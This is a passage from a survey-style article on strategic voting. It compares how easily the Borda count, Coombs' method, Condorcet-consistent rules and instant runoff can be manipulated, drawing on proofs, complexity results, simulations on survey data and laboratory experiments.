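The Borda figure comes from the equal steps in its scale. Suppose a false ballot elects X instead of the sincere winner W, and the voter prefers X to W. The sincere ballot already puts X at least one point ahead of W, and no ballot can put X more than m − 1 points ahead. The false ballot therefore shifts the gap by at most m − 2 points, so W's lead was no larger than that. Each extra sincere ballot moves X at least one point closer to W, and to every other candidate the voter likes less than X. None of them started with more points than W. After m − 2 copies X has caught up with them all, and the winner is X or someone the voter likes even more. (Exact ties need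 a little more care.)

A voter gets the full m − 2 by moving a rival from second place to last. When ten extra candidates joined the 45-40-15 election, bringing the total to 13, a single A supporter overturned B's ten-point lead this way. It would have taken m − 2 = 11 new honest A supporters to do the same.

### Why rules that follow majorities have high leverage

If the number of voters is odd, every Condorcet-consistent rule that treats voters alike has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. An example with 101 voters is enough to illustrate the short proof.

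1. Start with 150 voters, 50 for each of A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Whoever wins, one of the three groups gets its last choice. Suppose C wins, so the unlucky group is the one with A > B > C.
2. Take away 49 members of that group. This leaves 101 voters, of whom one ranks A > B > C.
3. If this voter submits B > C > A, 51 of the 101 ballots rank B first, so B wins.
4. If the voter instead stays honest and 49 like-minded neighbors turn up, the election is again the one with 150 voters, and C wins.

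One false ballot thus beats 49 honest ones, and the leverage is at least 50. Berker and colleagues prove a weaker bound of about n/3 for even numbers of voters.

The argument uses Condorcet consistency only in the third step, where the ballots contain just two different rankings. The bound therefore applies to any rule that always elects the first choice of the more common ranking in such a case. Berker and colleagues show that Coombs' method without the majority stop is one such rule. As the previous section noted, a majority that submits identical ballots elects its first choice under either version of Coombs' method.

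Berker and colleagues give no upper limit for elimination rules in general, but the same reasoning gives one for Coombs' method. With n − 1 extra copies, the voter's sincere ballots form a majority and elect the voter's favorite. For odd n, the leverage of Coombs' method therefore lies between (n − 1)/2 and n − 1 under either version.

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on the Borda count's guarantee if it treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election. Any limit on such a rule's leverage that holds for all electorate sizes must be at least m − 2. They found the proof with the help of the language model GPT-6.1 Sol. The condition that every candidate can win is necessary, because a rule that ignores all but three candidates and applies the Borda count to those has a leverage of only 1. It is still unknown whether the leverage of some rule grows with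 the electorate, but only slowly.

The theorem allows the Borda count to do worse than plurality at some sizes. For example, when a committee of eight chooses among ten candidates, plurality has a leverage of 4 and the Borda count has a leverage of 8.

### A rate of exchange and a rate of occurrence

A rule can have low leverage and still give voters frequent opportunities to gain from a false ballot, because leverage measures only how much one such ballot can achieve compared with honest votes in the worst election. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that several studies of frequency found the Borda count more manipulable than other rules, and they see no clear correlation between leverage and the frequency of manipulation.

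The worst elections for Condorcet-consistent rules are also peculiar. In the proof above, the 101 voters prefer A to B by 51 to 50, B to C by 51 to 50, and C to A by 100 to 1. One voter has so much power because the electorate is almost evenly divided in the first two comparisons. The voter uses the false ballot to compromise on B, not to bury anyone, and honest votes for A are a poor substitute for it because nearly everyone else ranks A below C.

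The running examples, where the aim is to bury B, show the opposite. The next table compares the numbers of false ballots from the previous section with the number of new honest voters, ranking A first and B second, needed to elect A. Ties go to B.

| Rule | False ballots, 45-40-15 election | New honest votes | False ballots, five-candidate election | New honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 11 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
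| Black | 36 | 11 | 48 | 5 |
| Minimax | 41 | 11 | None work | 5 |
| Coombs | 43 | 11 | 26 | 5 |

Under the Borda count, a false ballot is worth one honest vote in the first election and two and a half in the second. Under minimax it is worth about a quarter of an honest vote in the first and nothing in the second.

These figures are for groups, and Berker and colleagues warn that their results on leverage, which concerns a single voter, do not carry over to groups. In their example, two voters can gain by voting falsely together under Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the best record of head-to-head wins. Adding extra copies of their honest ballots, the same number for each voter, would not get them as good a result, no matter how many were added.

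Berker and colleagues seem too generous to the Borda count when they suggest that voters may have little incentive to manipulate it if they know little about others and can find supporters instead. A voter needs only a rough idea of who the main rival is to rank that rival last. This takes no effort, whereas finding 11 neighbors takes a good deal, and a determined voter could do both.

The argument is stronger where people can buy voting weight, as shareholders can. Suppose every voter may cast either one ballot of any kind or a sincere ballot with m − 2 extra copies. Under the Borda count, the sincere ballot with its copies is then at least as good for the voter as any single false ballot, whatever the others choose. This is not true under Condorcet-consistent rules or Coombs' method. If three voters' rankings form a majority cycle and all three cast sincere ballots with the extra copies,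 one of them gets their last choice and would do better by casting one ballot with another voter's ranking, however many copies are allowed.

### How much computing a false ballot takes

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed a different kind of protection, in which a rule may be open to manipulation in principle but the ballots needed are too hard to find in practice. Computer scientists usually make "too hard" precise with NP-hardness. A quick method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give quick methods for a large family of well-known problems in scheduling, packing and logic, and nobody has found one. A method is quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem can be NP-hard and still have many easy cases.

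The usual question is whether a group of a given size, knowing all the other ballots, can elect a chosen candidate. For one voter under the Borda count, the greedy procedure described earlier answers this quickly. Two voters have a harder task because they must coordinate the points they give the other candidates. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* with two honest ballots, C > A > B > P and B > C > A > P, which give A 3 points, B 4, C 5 and P none.

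Suppose two manipulators want P to win and ties favor P. Both rank P first, so P reaches 6 points. To keep P from losing, A can gain at most 3 more points, B 2 and C 1. Each manipulator must give these three rivals 2, 1 and 0 points in some order, for a total of 6 across both ballots, so each rival must gain exactly its limit. This happens if one manipulator submits P > B > A > C and the other P > A > C > B. The greedy procedure misses this solution. Its first ballot, P > A > B > C, brings all three rivals to 5, and the second lifts one of them to 7, above P's 6.

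With many candidates, this becomes an NP-hard puzzle, which asks whether the numbers from 1 to q can be written in two orders so that their sums, place by place, match a given list of q numbers. Davies and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a Borda election with two manipulators. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same result that year in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. Their version needs only three honest voters, so the difficulty comes from the number of candidates.

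Under elimination rules, even a single voter can face an NP-hard task, as Davies and colleagues proved for both versions of Coombs' method. A voter's last-place vote moves up the ballot as candidates are eliminated, so one ballot can settle a long series of near-ties. In the election they constructed, each near-tie represents a decision to include or leave out a set of three items. The voter's candidate wins only if the chosen sets cover every item exactly once, and finding such a collection of sets is another classic NP-hard problem. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011) used a similar problem in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* to prove that one voter's task is also NP-hard under those two rules.

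The next table adds earlier results on ranked pairs, minimax and instant runoff that these papers cite, and one result from *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013).

| Rule | Smallest group with an NP-hard task, when the number of candidates is unlimited |
|---|---|
| Coombs, Baldwin, Nanson, ranked pairs, instant runoff | One voter |
| Borda count, minimax | Two voters |
| Schulze | None: a quick method exists for any number |

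A Condorcet-consistent rule is therefore not necessarily computationally hard to manipulate. Schulze's rule and ranked pairs both elect the Condorcet winner and resolve a three-candidate cycle the same way, yet they appear at opposite ends of the table.

### What hardness protects

An NP-hardness proof rules out a quick method that works in every election, unless P = NP. It gives no protection against a single voter when there are few candidates, because any computer can test every possible ballot (120 for five candidates). Tom Coleman and Vanessa Teague proved in 2007 that groups also have an easy task under Coombs' method without the majority stop when the number of candidates is limited, even if some votes carry more weight than others, as at a shareholders' meeting. Under other rules, a group with weighted votes faces an NP-hard task even with few candidates: three under the Borda count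 and Baldwin's rule, and four under Nanson's.

Larger elections are often easy too. Davies and colleagues tested methods that fit the manipulators' points into the room each rival has before overtaking the preferred candidate. The best of these, Average Fit, gives the next points to the rival who can absorb the most per remaining ballot. In tests with four to 128 candidates, it found the smallest possible group of manipulators in 99 percent of 32,502 elections with random ballots, and in 99.7 percent of 31,529 elections in which voters tended to agree with one another. The greedy procedure found it in about three quarters of the elections of each kind.

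Under the Borda count, even the greedy procedure requires at most one manipulator more than the minimum. So the NP-hard part is deciding whether a group could succeed with one fewer member, which hardly matters to a party with hundreds of supporters.

Baldwin's and Nanson's rules are harder to manipulate. In elections with five candidates and five honest voters casting random ballots, Narodytska and colleagues found that Average Fit achieved the minimum number of manipulators 99.8 percent of the time under the Borda count, but only 76 percent under Baldwin's rule and 78 percent under Nanson's. The greedy procedure's guarantee also no longer holds. Under Baldwin's rule with seven candidates, the number of unnecessary manipulators it uses can grow without limit as the electorate grows.

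The greedy procedure can still succeed when it uses more manipulators than the minimum. When Narodytska and colleagues ran it against 128 random ballots with 128 candidates, about 12 manipulators on average were enough to elect the chosen candidate under either rule. Random ballots leave the candidates nearly tied, so real elections may well take more manipulators.

Later work has mostly weakened the protection further. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) credits Yang and Guo (2016) with exact methods for the Borda count whose running time rises steeply with the number of candidates but only moderately with the number of honest voters. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* (2014), Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues also cite a proof by Felix Brandt and others that many manipulation problems become easy under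 every Condorcet-consistent rule when ballots are single-peaked.

All these results assume that the manipulators know every other ballot. The usual defense is that uncertainty could only make the calculation harder. That is reasonable for a group that wants to guarantee a result with as few members as possible, but a party can tell its supporters to put the main rival last without doing that calculation.

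## Simulations of how often each rule can be manipulated

Simulations estimate how often voters could benefit from casting false ballots, which worst-case theorems do not measure. Researchers generate thousands of electorates, count the sincere ballots under each rule, and check whether some group of voters could, by voting differently, have elected a candidate they all prefer to the winner. A rule's manipulability rate is the share of elections in which such a group exists.

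These rates depend on the generous assumptions described earlier: full information, perfect coordination and no reply from other voters. They also don't reflect how many voters a manipulation requires. The 45-40-15 election counts equally against the Borda count, where 11 voters can overturn the result, and minimax, where it takes 41. Green-Armytage and colleagues mention several alternatives, such as weighting each opportunity by the number of voters it needs or by how easily others could block it. They prefer the simple version because it needs no extra assumptions, and they warn that it is harder to determine how often voters would actually manipulate.

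Nobody can try every combination of ballots, since 99 voters and three candidates already allow 6⁹⁹ of them. Green-Armytage therefore wrote a separate test for each rule. For the Borda count, his program puts a candidate Q first on the ballot of every voter who prefers Q to the winner. It then gives the next places on those ballots to candidates who can no longer catch Q, and the last places to those who still could.

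### How researchers generate electorates

The simplest model, impartial culture, makes every ranking equally likely for every voter. In a large electorate this produces near-ties, which are easy to overturn. Suppose 100 voters hold each of the six rankings of A, B and C, and one more voter ranks A > B > C. Under the Borda count A wins with 602 points to B's 601 and C's 600. If two of the C > B > A voters move B into first place, B wins by 603 to 602.

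Instant runoff is an exception. A has 201 of the 601 first places, so B and C cannot both overtake A in the first round, and A beats either of them in the final by 301 to 300. Green-Armytage found the same contrast in simulated three-candidate elections. With nine voters, the manipulability rates were 59 percent for the Borda count, 62 percent for Coombs' method, 35 percent for minimax and 14 percent for instant runoff. With 999 voters, the first three rates were all 100 percent, while instant runoff's was 17 percent. Impartial culture therefore makes the Borda count and minimax look equally manipulable with many voters, because it assumes elections far closer than real ones.

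Another model, which Kamwa used to study truncation, treats every division of the electorate among the possible rankings as equally likely. This allows more lopsided results. Spatial models place voters and candidates at random points in a space of one or more political dimensions, and each voter prefers the nearer candidate. With only one dimension, every voter ranks one of the two candidates at the ends last, which Green-Armytage and colleagues consider totally inconsistent with real rankings of political candidates.

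Surveys are a more realistic source of voter preferences. Respondents rate politicians on a numerical scale, and researchers treat any three of those politicians as the candidates in an election. Respondents have little reason to lie, because no election depends on their answers.

### Results from German surveys

Green-Armytage and colleagues used 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of about 1,000 respondents. They made an election from every possible set of three politicians and tested 54 voting rules on the resulting 126,637 elections. They also checked how often sincere voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating, which they treat as a measure of welfare.

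| Rule | Elections immune to manipulation | Sincere winner has the highest total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 62.3% | 95.42% |
| Coombs, without the majority stop | 65.7% | 94.85% |
| Coombs with a Condorcet provision | 76.3% | 95.20% |
| Black | 76.9% | 95.24% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.27% |
| Baldwin | 84.4% | 95.17% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.19% |
| Nanson | 84.6% | 95.19% |
| Instant runoff | 98.0% | 94.45% |
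| Instant runoff with a Condorcet provision | 98.0% | 95.16% |

Borda narrowly has the best welfare score in the table. It elects the highest-rated candidate in about 330 more of the 126,637 elections than instant runoff with a Condorcet provision does, but it is open to manipulation in about 45,000 more. The Condorcet-consistent rules have nearly identical welfare scores because almost all the elections have a Condorcet winner, whom they all elect.

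The welfare scores also assume that people vote sincerely, which is least plausible under the rules where they can most often gain by voting insincerely. The Borda count's small welfare advantage is therefore the least certain number in its row.

The majority stop would help Coombs' method, which must score between 65.7 and 76.3 percent on these surveys when the stop is included. With three candidates, a group can exploit the stop only by giving its candidate a majority of first places, and a majority that large could also win without the stop. The stop therefore cannot make an immune election manipulable, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from adding a Condorcet provision, which never lowers this kind of rule's resistance. A candidate with a majority of first places is a Condorcet winner, so the two versions of Coombs are identical once the provision is added.

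Many of the 126,637 elections share the same respondents and politicians, so they are not fully independent. But Green-Armytage and colleagues found the same broad pattern in 847 elections from US surveys, in an eight-dimensional spatial model and in the model with equally likely divisions. In all of them, instant runoff, with or without a Condorcet provision, was the most resistant rule apart from drawing a ballot at random, and resistance fell steadily from instant runoff through Baldwin's rule to Coombs' method.

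Exact calculations also favour Copeland's rule over the Borda count. In *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002) worked out which three-candidate elections are open to manipulation under each rule. A single voter always has substantially more opportunities to manipulate under the Borda count, although the rates for both rules fall as the electorate grows. They could calculate the rates for groups of voters only in small electorates, where the Borda count was again more vulnerable. They also give an example in which voters can manipulate Copeland's rule but not the Borda count, so neither rule is safer in every election.

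### More dimensions and more candidates

Green-Armytage simulated elections with up to six candidates. The table shows the percentage of elections open to manipulation, so lower is better. The spatial elections have 99 voters each, and the surveys come from US presidential election years.

| Rule | One dimension, 3 candidates | One dimension, 6 | Four dimensions, 3 | Four dimensions, 6 | US surveys, 3 | US surveys, 6 |
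|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 50.9 | 99.8 | 44.9 | 90.9 | 55.3 | 92.1 |
| Coombs, without the stop | 18.6 | 78.4 | 39.7 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 98.5 |
| Minimax | 15.3 | 74.2 | 19.8 | 48.6 | 28.0 | 56.8 |
| Instant runoff | 17.1 | 73.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 22.1 |

Coombs' method resists manipulation well with three candidates on a line, because no voter sincerely ranks the middle candidate, who usually wins, last. This protection weakens when voters disagree along several dimensions, since they then also disagree about who is worst. In the US surveys, Coombs' method is more manipulable than the Borda count, the reverse of the German result. One possible reason is that a leading American politician is often the other party's last choice, so few extra last-place votes are needed to eliminate them. The simulations don't settle which of the two rules is easier to manipulate.

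Instant runoff's advantage over minimax also depends on having more than one dimension. In one dimension, the two are about equally vulnerable to manipulation. In two dimensions with three candidates, minimax can be manipulated in 19 percent of elections and instant runoff in 6.5 percent.

Adding candidates makes every rule easier to manipulate but does not change the broad order of the rules. This may not hold when positional rules are compared with each other. Under impartial culture, Pritchard and Wilson (2009) found that the resistance of positional rules to manipulation looks quite different with five or six candidates than with three or four.

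The test assumes perfect coordination, but one simple instruction is usually enough: everyone who prefers Q to the winner ranks Q first and the winner last. When Green-Armytage repeated the test with only this instruction, it worked for 97 percent of the opportunities under the Borda count, 98 percent under Coombs' method and 96 percent under minimax, averaged over his three sources of electorates. Under instant runoff, which offers fewer opportunities, it worked for only 67 percent, because the remaining cases require voters to divide their first places in a planned way.

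He also tested burying and compromising separately. These are the rates for three candidates in the US surveys:

| Rule | Burying alone works | Compromising alone works |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 29.7% | 20.2% |
| Coombs, without the stop | 64.7% | 0% |
| Minimax | 20.9% | 0.8% |
| Instant runoff | 0% | 2.0% |
| Plurality | 0% | 29.1% |

The zero for Coombs' method holds in every election. Voters who prefer Q to the winner already rank Q above the winner, so while the winner is still in the count, moving Q higher cannot change which remaining candidate their ballots rank last. The eliminations therefore stay the same, and the winner still wins. The Borda count is the only rule here under which both strategies often work.

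### A model with one favored ranking

Durand uses a model that Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Each voter adopts a fixed ranking, A > B > C and so on, with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Impartial culture is the case where θ is zero. In a large electorate, A's share of the vote against each rival is about (1 + θ)/2, so when θ is 0.2, A beats each of them by roughly 60 to 40.

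Durand proved that each standard ranked rule has a critical value of θ. In a large electorate, voters can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below this value and almost never if it is above. The transition sharpens quickly as the number of voters grows.

To find the Borda count's critical value, suppose everyone who prefers B to A ranks B first and A last. A candidate's Borda total is the sum of its head-to-head votes, measured here as shares of the electorate.

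1. Half of the random voters, (1 − θ)/2, prefer B to A. The other half and the θ voters with the fixed ranking vote sincerely, so A leads B by θ in the contest between them.
2. Take any of the m − 2 other candidates and call it X. A gets votes against X only from sincere voters who rank A above both B and X, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3.
3. B beats X on all the manipulators' ballots and on every sincere ballot of the form A > B > X. These ballots add up to θ + 2(1 − θ)/3.
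4. B therefore gains (1 − θ)/3 on A for each such candidate. B overtakes A if (m − 2)(1 − θ)/3 is greater than θ, which rearranges to θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1).

The manipulators must also keep the other candidates below B. Durand shows that they can always do this by choosing how to order the candidates in the middle of their ballots, with some manipulators using one order and others the reverse if necessary.

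With five candidates, the formula gives a critical value of 0.5. Just below that value, about 60 percent of voters rank A first, yet B's supporters can still take the victory from A. With eleven candidates, the critical value is 0.75, and B's supporters can do this even when about 77 percent of voters rank A first.

For minimax and Black's rule, the critical values follow from the pair-safe and resistant conditions described earlier. A fraction θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the voters rank A above both B and X, so A is pair-safe when θ is above 1/7 and resistant when θ is above 1/4, for any number of candidates.

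Under Coombs' method, the buriers must give A more last places than the bottom candidate of the fixed ranking has. That candidate's share of last places is θ from the fixed ranking plus (1 − θ)/(2m) from the other sincere voters, so the critical value is (m − 1)/(3m − 1). Instant runoff has a critical value of zero, because any positive θ gives A an above-average share of first places in every round.

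| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 11 candidates | Share A needs against each rival to be safe, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Coombs, without the stop | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 64% |
| Black | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Baldwin, Nanson | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 57% |
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any majority |

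The last column applies only to electorates that fit the model. In the 45-40-15 election, for example, B beats A by only 55 to 45. The column still shows how much larger a lead the Borda count requires. As candidates are added, the Borda count's critical value approaches 1, a value that would require every voter to have the same ranking.

### Tests on Netflix ratings and US ballots

A model with one parameter cannot describe real voters in detail, so Durand tested whether it at least puts the rules in the right order. One dataset had 11,215 electorates derived from Netflix ratings, with three to eleven candidates and between 1,000 and about 92,000 voters. The other had 10,044 electorates derived from 162 sets of ranked ballots collected by FairVote, an American group that promotes ranked-choice voting. Durand produced several versions of each original electorate by adding random noise, which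 broke ties in the ratings and filled in blanks on the ballots.

For five candidates, the order of the critical values closely matched the order of the manipulability rates in both datasets, even though Durand did not fit the model to either one. The overall rates were much lower in the US elections than in the Netflix data, but the rules ranked in nearly the same order. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule differed from one another by less than half a percentage point, as did Baldwin's and Nanson's rules.

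Adding candidates also affected the Borda count as predicted. In the Netflix data, it was manipulable about as often as Black's rule with three candidates, but the comparison grew steadily worse for it as the number of candidates increased. The rate for instant runoff stayed below 12 percent regardless of the number of candidates. Durand's thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, had reached the same conclusion about both rules using several other models and data from real votes.

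Coombs' method fit the model less well and was consistently more manipulable than predicted. Durand attributes this to the model having only one unusually unpopular candidate. Every voter with the fixed ranking puts that candidate last, which makes it hard for buriers to give A even more last places. Real voters may spread their last places more widely, as in the five-candidate election, where 26 buriers were enough.

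Many voters in the US data ranked only a few candidates. Filling the blanks at random spreads last-place votes across the candidates they left out, which makes burying easier under Coombs' method. But the Netflix rankings are complete, and Coombs' method did worse than predicted there too.

### Instant runoff and the argument for Condorcet rules

If resistance to manipulation were all that mattered, these results would favor instant runoff, which is not Condorcet-consistent. Condorcet consistency also doesn't guarantee high resistance: Black's rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, yet it was slightly more manipulable than plurality in the German surveys. The simulations give a good reason to prefer minimax or Baldwin's rule to the Borda count and Coombs' method, but not to prefer minimax to instant runoff.

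Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend adding a Condorcet provision to instant runoff. In their three-candidate elections, this left instant runoff's resistance to manipulation unchanged and raised its welfare score by 0.7 percentage points.

Green-Armytage also simulated manipulation by candidates, measuring how often a losing candidate could get a winner they prefer by withdrawing, or by entering a race and still losing. The figures come from a four-dimensional model with 99 voters. For the second column, two candidates start in the race and five more could join.

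| Rule | A loser gains by withdrawing, 5 candidates | A loser gains by entering, 5 possible entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Coombs, without the stop | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Minimax | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Instant runoff | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Plurality | 25.1% | 0.8% |

Minimax does well in both columns because a Condorcet winner still beats every remaining candidate after a loser withdraws. Under instant runoff, a losing candidate can eliminate the Condorcet winner early and then lose the final round, so that candidate's supporters would have done better without their favorite on the ballot. This problem becomes more common as the number of candidates grows. With 35 candidates, withdrawal could help some loser in 64 percent of elections under instant runoff, compared with 2.2 percent under minimax. The Borda count has the opposite problem, which fits the earlier finding that a party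 can gain by adding candidates.

### When other voters reply

It would be more realistic to test whether the victims of a manipulation could respond with a counter-threat. This is a change of ballots that leaves the manipulators worse off than if they had voted sincerely. Kelly considered comparing rules by whether they are strategy-proof once such threats are allowed, but objected that this sorts rules into at most two grades, which is too coarse to be very useful.

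Green-Armytage studied replies by asking whether there is any set of ballots, sincere or not, that no group of voters would want to change. When there is a sincere Condorcet winner, such a set exists under plurality, instant runoff, minimax and Coombs' method, and every such set elects the Condorcet winner. A majority of voters prefer the Condorcet winner to any given rival, and they can vote in a way that keeps that rival from winning whatever the others do.

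Under the Borda count there may be no stable set of ballots. Suppose 55 voters rank A > B > C and 45 rank B > C > A, so a majority ranks A first. If everyone votes sincerely, B wins with 145 points to A's 110 and C's 45. If the 55 bury B by submitting A > C > B, A wins with 110 points to C's 100 and B's 90. The other 45 prefer C to A, so they can respond by submitting C > B > A, which elects C with 145 points. If the 55 then return to their sincere ballots, A wins again by 110 to B's 100. The 45 can then return to theirs, which elects B and brings the ballots back to where they started.

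Dividing its second-place votes between B and C does not help the majority. At least 28 of the 55 must put the same rival second, and the other 45 can lift that rival to at least 118 points, against A's 110, by ranking it first and A last. With three candidates, a majority can guarantee its favorite's victory under the Borda count only if it contains more than four sevenths of the voters, and this share rises toward two thirds as candidates are added. Under instant runoff, Coombs' method or minimax, the 55 can guarantee A's victory by all submitting A > B > C.

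## Experiments with voters who know little about the others

The simulations assume that a group knows every ballot and coordinates perfectly, but laboratory experiments do not have to. Researchers pay participants according to who wins, control what they know about the other voters, and record how they vote. The results suggest that many people can find a false ballot that helps them when they see all the other ballots, but few try to bury a rival when they have to guess how others will vote.

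### Burying without seeing the other ballots

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, put 144 people, mostly undergraduates, into committees of three that chose among four candidates by the Borda count. The first voter's ranking was A > B > C > D, the second's was B > A > C > D and the third's was C > B > A > D. The first voter knew all three rankings, while the other two knew only their own. A first place earned 4 points and a last place 1. If the second and third voters are sincere, the first voter's ballot has these effects:

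| First voter's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D (sincere) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | B |
| A > D > C > B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | A |
| B > A > C > D | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | B |

The greedy procedure produces the second ballot. The first voter earned €4.20 if A won, €2.70 for B, €0.90 for C and nothing for D, so using this ballot to elect A instead of B was worth €1.50. But it gives A a lead of only one point. If the second voter swaps A and C, C wins and the first voter earns €1.80 less than with B. A voter who is sure of getting B without burying, and who thinks burying will elect either A or C, can expect to earn more by burying only if the chance of A winning is above 6/11, or about 55 percent.

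Each person took each role once and learned the results only at the end. In half the sessions, the first voter voted without seeing the other ballots. Of these 72 decisions, only 10 would have elected A against sincere opponents. Another 17 were sincere, and 34 ranked B first, mostly by using the third ballot in the table. These 34 voters gave up their favorite to protect the candidate who would have won anyway, a choice Kube and Puppe call satisficing. The other 11 decisions fit no clear pattern.

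In the remaining sessions, the first voter voted after the other two and saw both of their ballots. Of those who could then get a better winner, 50 percent did so with one set of payoffs and 52 percent with another. Uncertainty about the other ballots therefore seems to explain much of the restraint. A wish for equal payments does not seem to explain it, because the results hardly changed when Kube and Puppe altered which candidate gave everyone the same amount.

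The caution had some basis, since about a quarter of the voters who knew only their own ranking voted insincerely. The experiment shows that people avoid manipulating under uncertainty, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such manipulation fails. Berker and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that such manipulation is perilous.

Kube and Puppe regard the 50 percent rate as an upper bound, because real elections are more complex and real voters have less practice. The Borda count would still be vulnerable at a somewhat lower rate. If half of A's 45 supporters in the 45-40-15 election buried B and everyone else voted sincerely, there would be twice as many false ballots as the 11 A needs. If A's supporters instead behaved like the people who could not see the other ballots, about six would bury B and 21 would rank B first, so B would win easily.

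The upper bound is also doubtful for elections with parties. The people in this experiment had to work out a false ballot alone, with no results to learn from and no one to tell them whom to put last. The experiment did not measure how many people would follow a party's instructions.

### Repeated elections and misleading polls

People had more chance to learn in an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*. They divided 168 people into groups of 14, which each held eight elections with the same voters and candidates. Everyone knew these payoffs:

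| Voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue loses to either rival by 8 to 6 but wins a sincere plurality vote, because the majority splits between Orange and Green. Borda used an example of this kind to argue for his method. On sincere Borda ballots Blue gets 12 points, and Orange and Green get 15 each if Blue's supporters divide their second places evenly. Supporters of Orange and Green can each help their favorite by ranking the other last, but this gives Blue a point. Blue wins if two voters from one camp and one from the other do this.

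The groups used plurality, the Borda count or approval voting, in which voters support as many candidates as they like. Half of the groups also held a poll before each election. The table counts an approval ballot as sincere if it approves only the voter's favorite or both Orange and Green. Blue's wins include a share of any tie.

| Rule | Sincere ballots from Orange and Green supporters, no polls | With polls | Blue wins, no polls | With polls |
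|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60% | 62% | 26% | 20% |
| Approval | 87% | 93% | 19% | 15% |
| Borda count | 72% | 76% | 10% | 11% |

Under the Borda count, 19 percent of the Orange and Green supporters' ballots buried the other majority candidate when there were no polls, and 13.5 percent did so when there were. That is an average of between one and two such ballots per election, and it takes three to elect Blue. Blue, the candidate most voters liked least, nevertheless won about one election in ten, which could not have happened if everyone had voted sincerely. This compares well with plurality, although with so few sessions the difference is only marginally significant.

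The Orange and Green supporters also responded to the risk that Blue would win. They buried significantly more often when Blue had trailed in the previous poll or election than when Blue had looked strong. Fear of a Blue victory deterred burying more than the game of chicken might suggest, perhaps because each group voted together eight times and could see how close Blue came.

The polls helped little under the Borda count because voters manipulated them too. Only 32 percent of the responses from Orange and Green supporters were sincere. Blue's supporters abstained more than two thirds of the time, apparently to make Blue look harmless and encourage the others to bury. When a single candidate led a Borda poll, that candidate won or tied the election in only 18 of 42 cases. Under plurality, a candidate who led or tied for the lead in the poll won or tied in 43 of 48 elections.

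A voter who uses polls to choose a false ballot may therefore find them least reliable under the rule where burying is most tempting. This problem is probably smaller in a national poll, where one respondent among a thousand gains little by lying. The voters in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment also knew everyone's preferences exactly and were uncertain only about how others would vote, so it does not show how people vote when they are unsure who the main rival is.

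Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the same three rules using a level-k model, which classifies people by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Plurality produced the most sincere votes and the most best responses, meaning the best ballots a voter could cast given how the others were likely to vote. The Borda count produced the fewest of both, so people departed from their true rankings more often than under plurality, but less skillfully. Forsythe and colleagues found more sincere ballots under the Borda count than under plurality, but plurality voters in their election had an obvious reason to compromise. The order therefore depends on the preferences that researchers assign to voters.

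### Experiments with head-to-head majorities

There seems to be no laboratory experiment on strategic voting under Coombs' method, and there are very few on Condorcet-consistent rules. The most useful is *La manipulation stratégique des règles de vote* (Béhue, Favardin and Lepelley, 2009), which tested the Borda count, plurality and Copeland's rule on 47 people with full information. *La question du vote* (Baujard, Igersheim and Laslier, 2016) describes the elections in detail.

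In one Copeland election, the three voters' rankings are A > B > C, B > A > C and C > B > A, and ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. B is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter buries B by ranking it last, C beats B, which creates the kind of false cycle described earlier, and A wins the tie. The third voter, who likes A least, can restore B's win by ranking B above C, their favorite.

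Béhue and colleagues compared elections like this one with others in which nobody could block the manipulation.

| Rule | Sincere winner elected, no reply possible | Sincere winner elected, reply possible |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 41% | 71% |
| Plurality | 50% | 95% |
| Copeland | 30% | 85% |

People evidently found the false ballots when it was safe to cast them, and under all three rules they manipulated much less successfully when someone could respond. They learned at a similar pace under each rule. The table is weak evidence for ranking the rules, though, because Béhue and colleagues held only one session per rule and used different preferences for each rule in the elections with a reply. The elections without a reply used the same majority cycle under all three rules, so there was no Condorcet winner to defeat, and voters could succeed by compromising.

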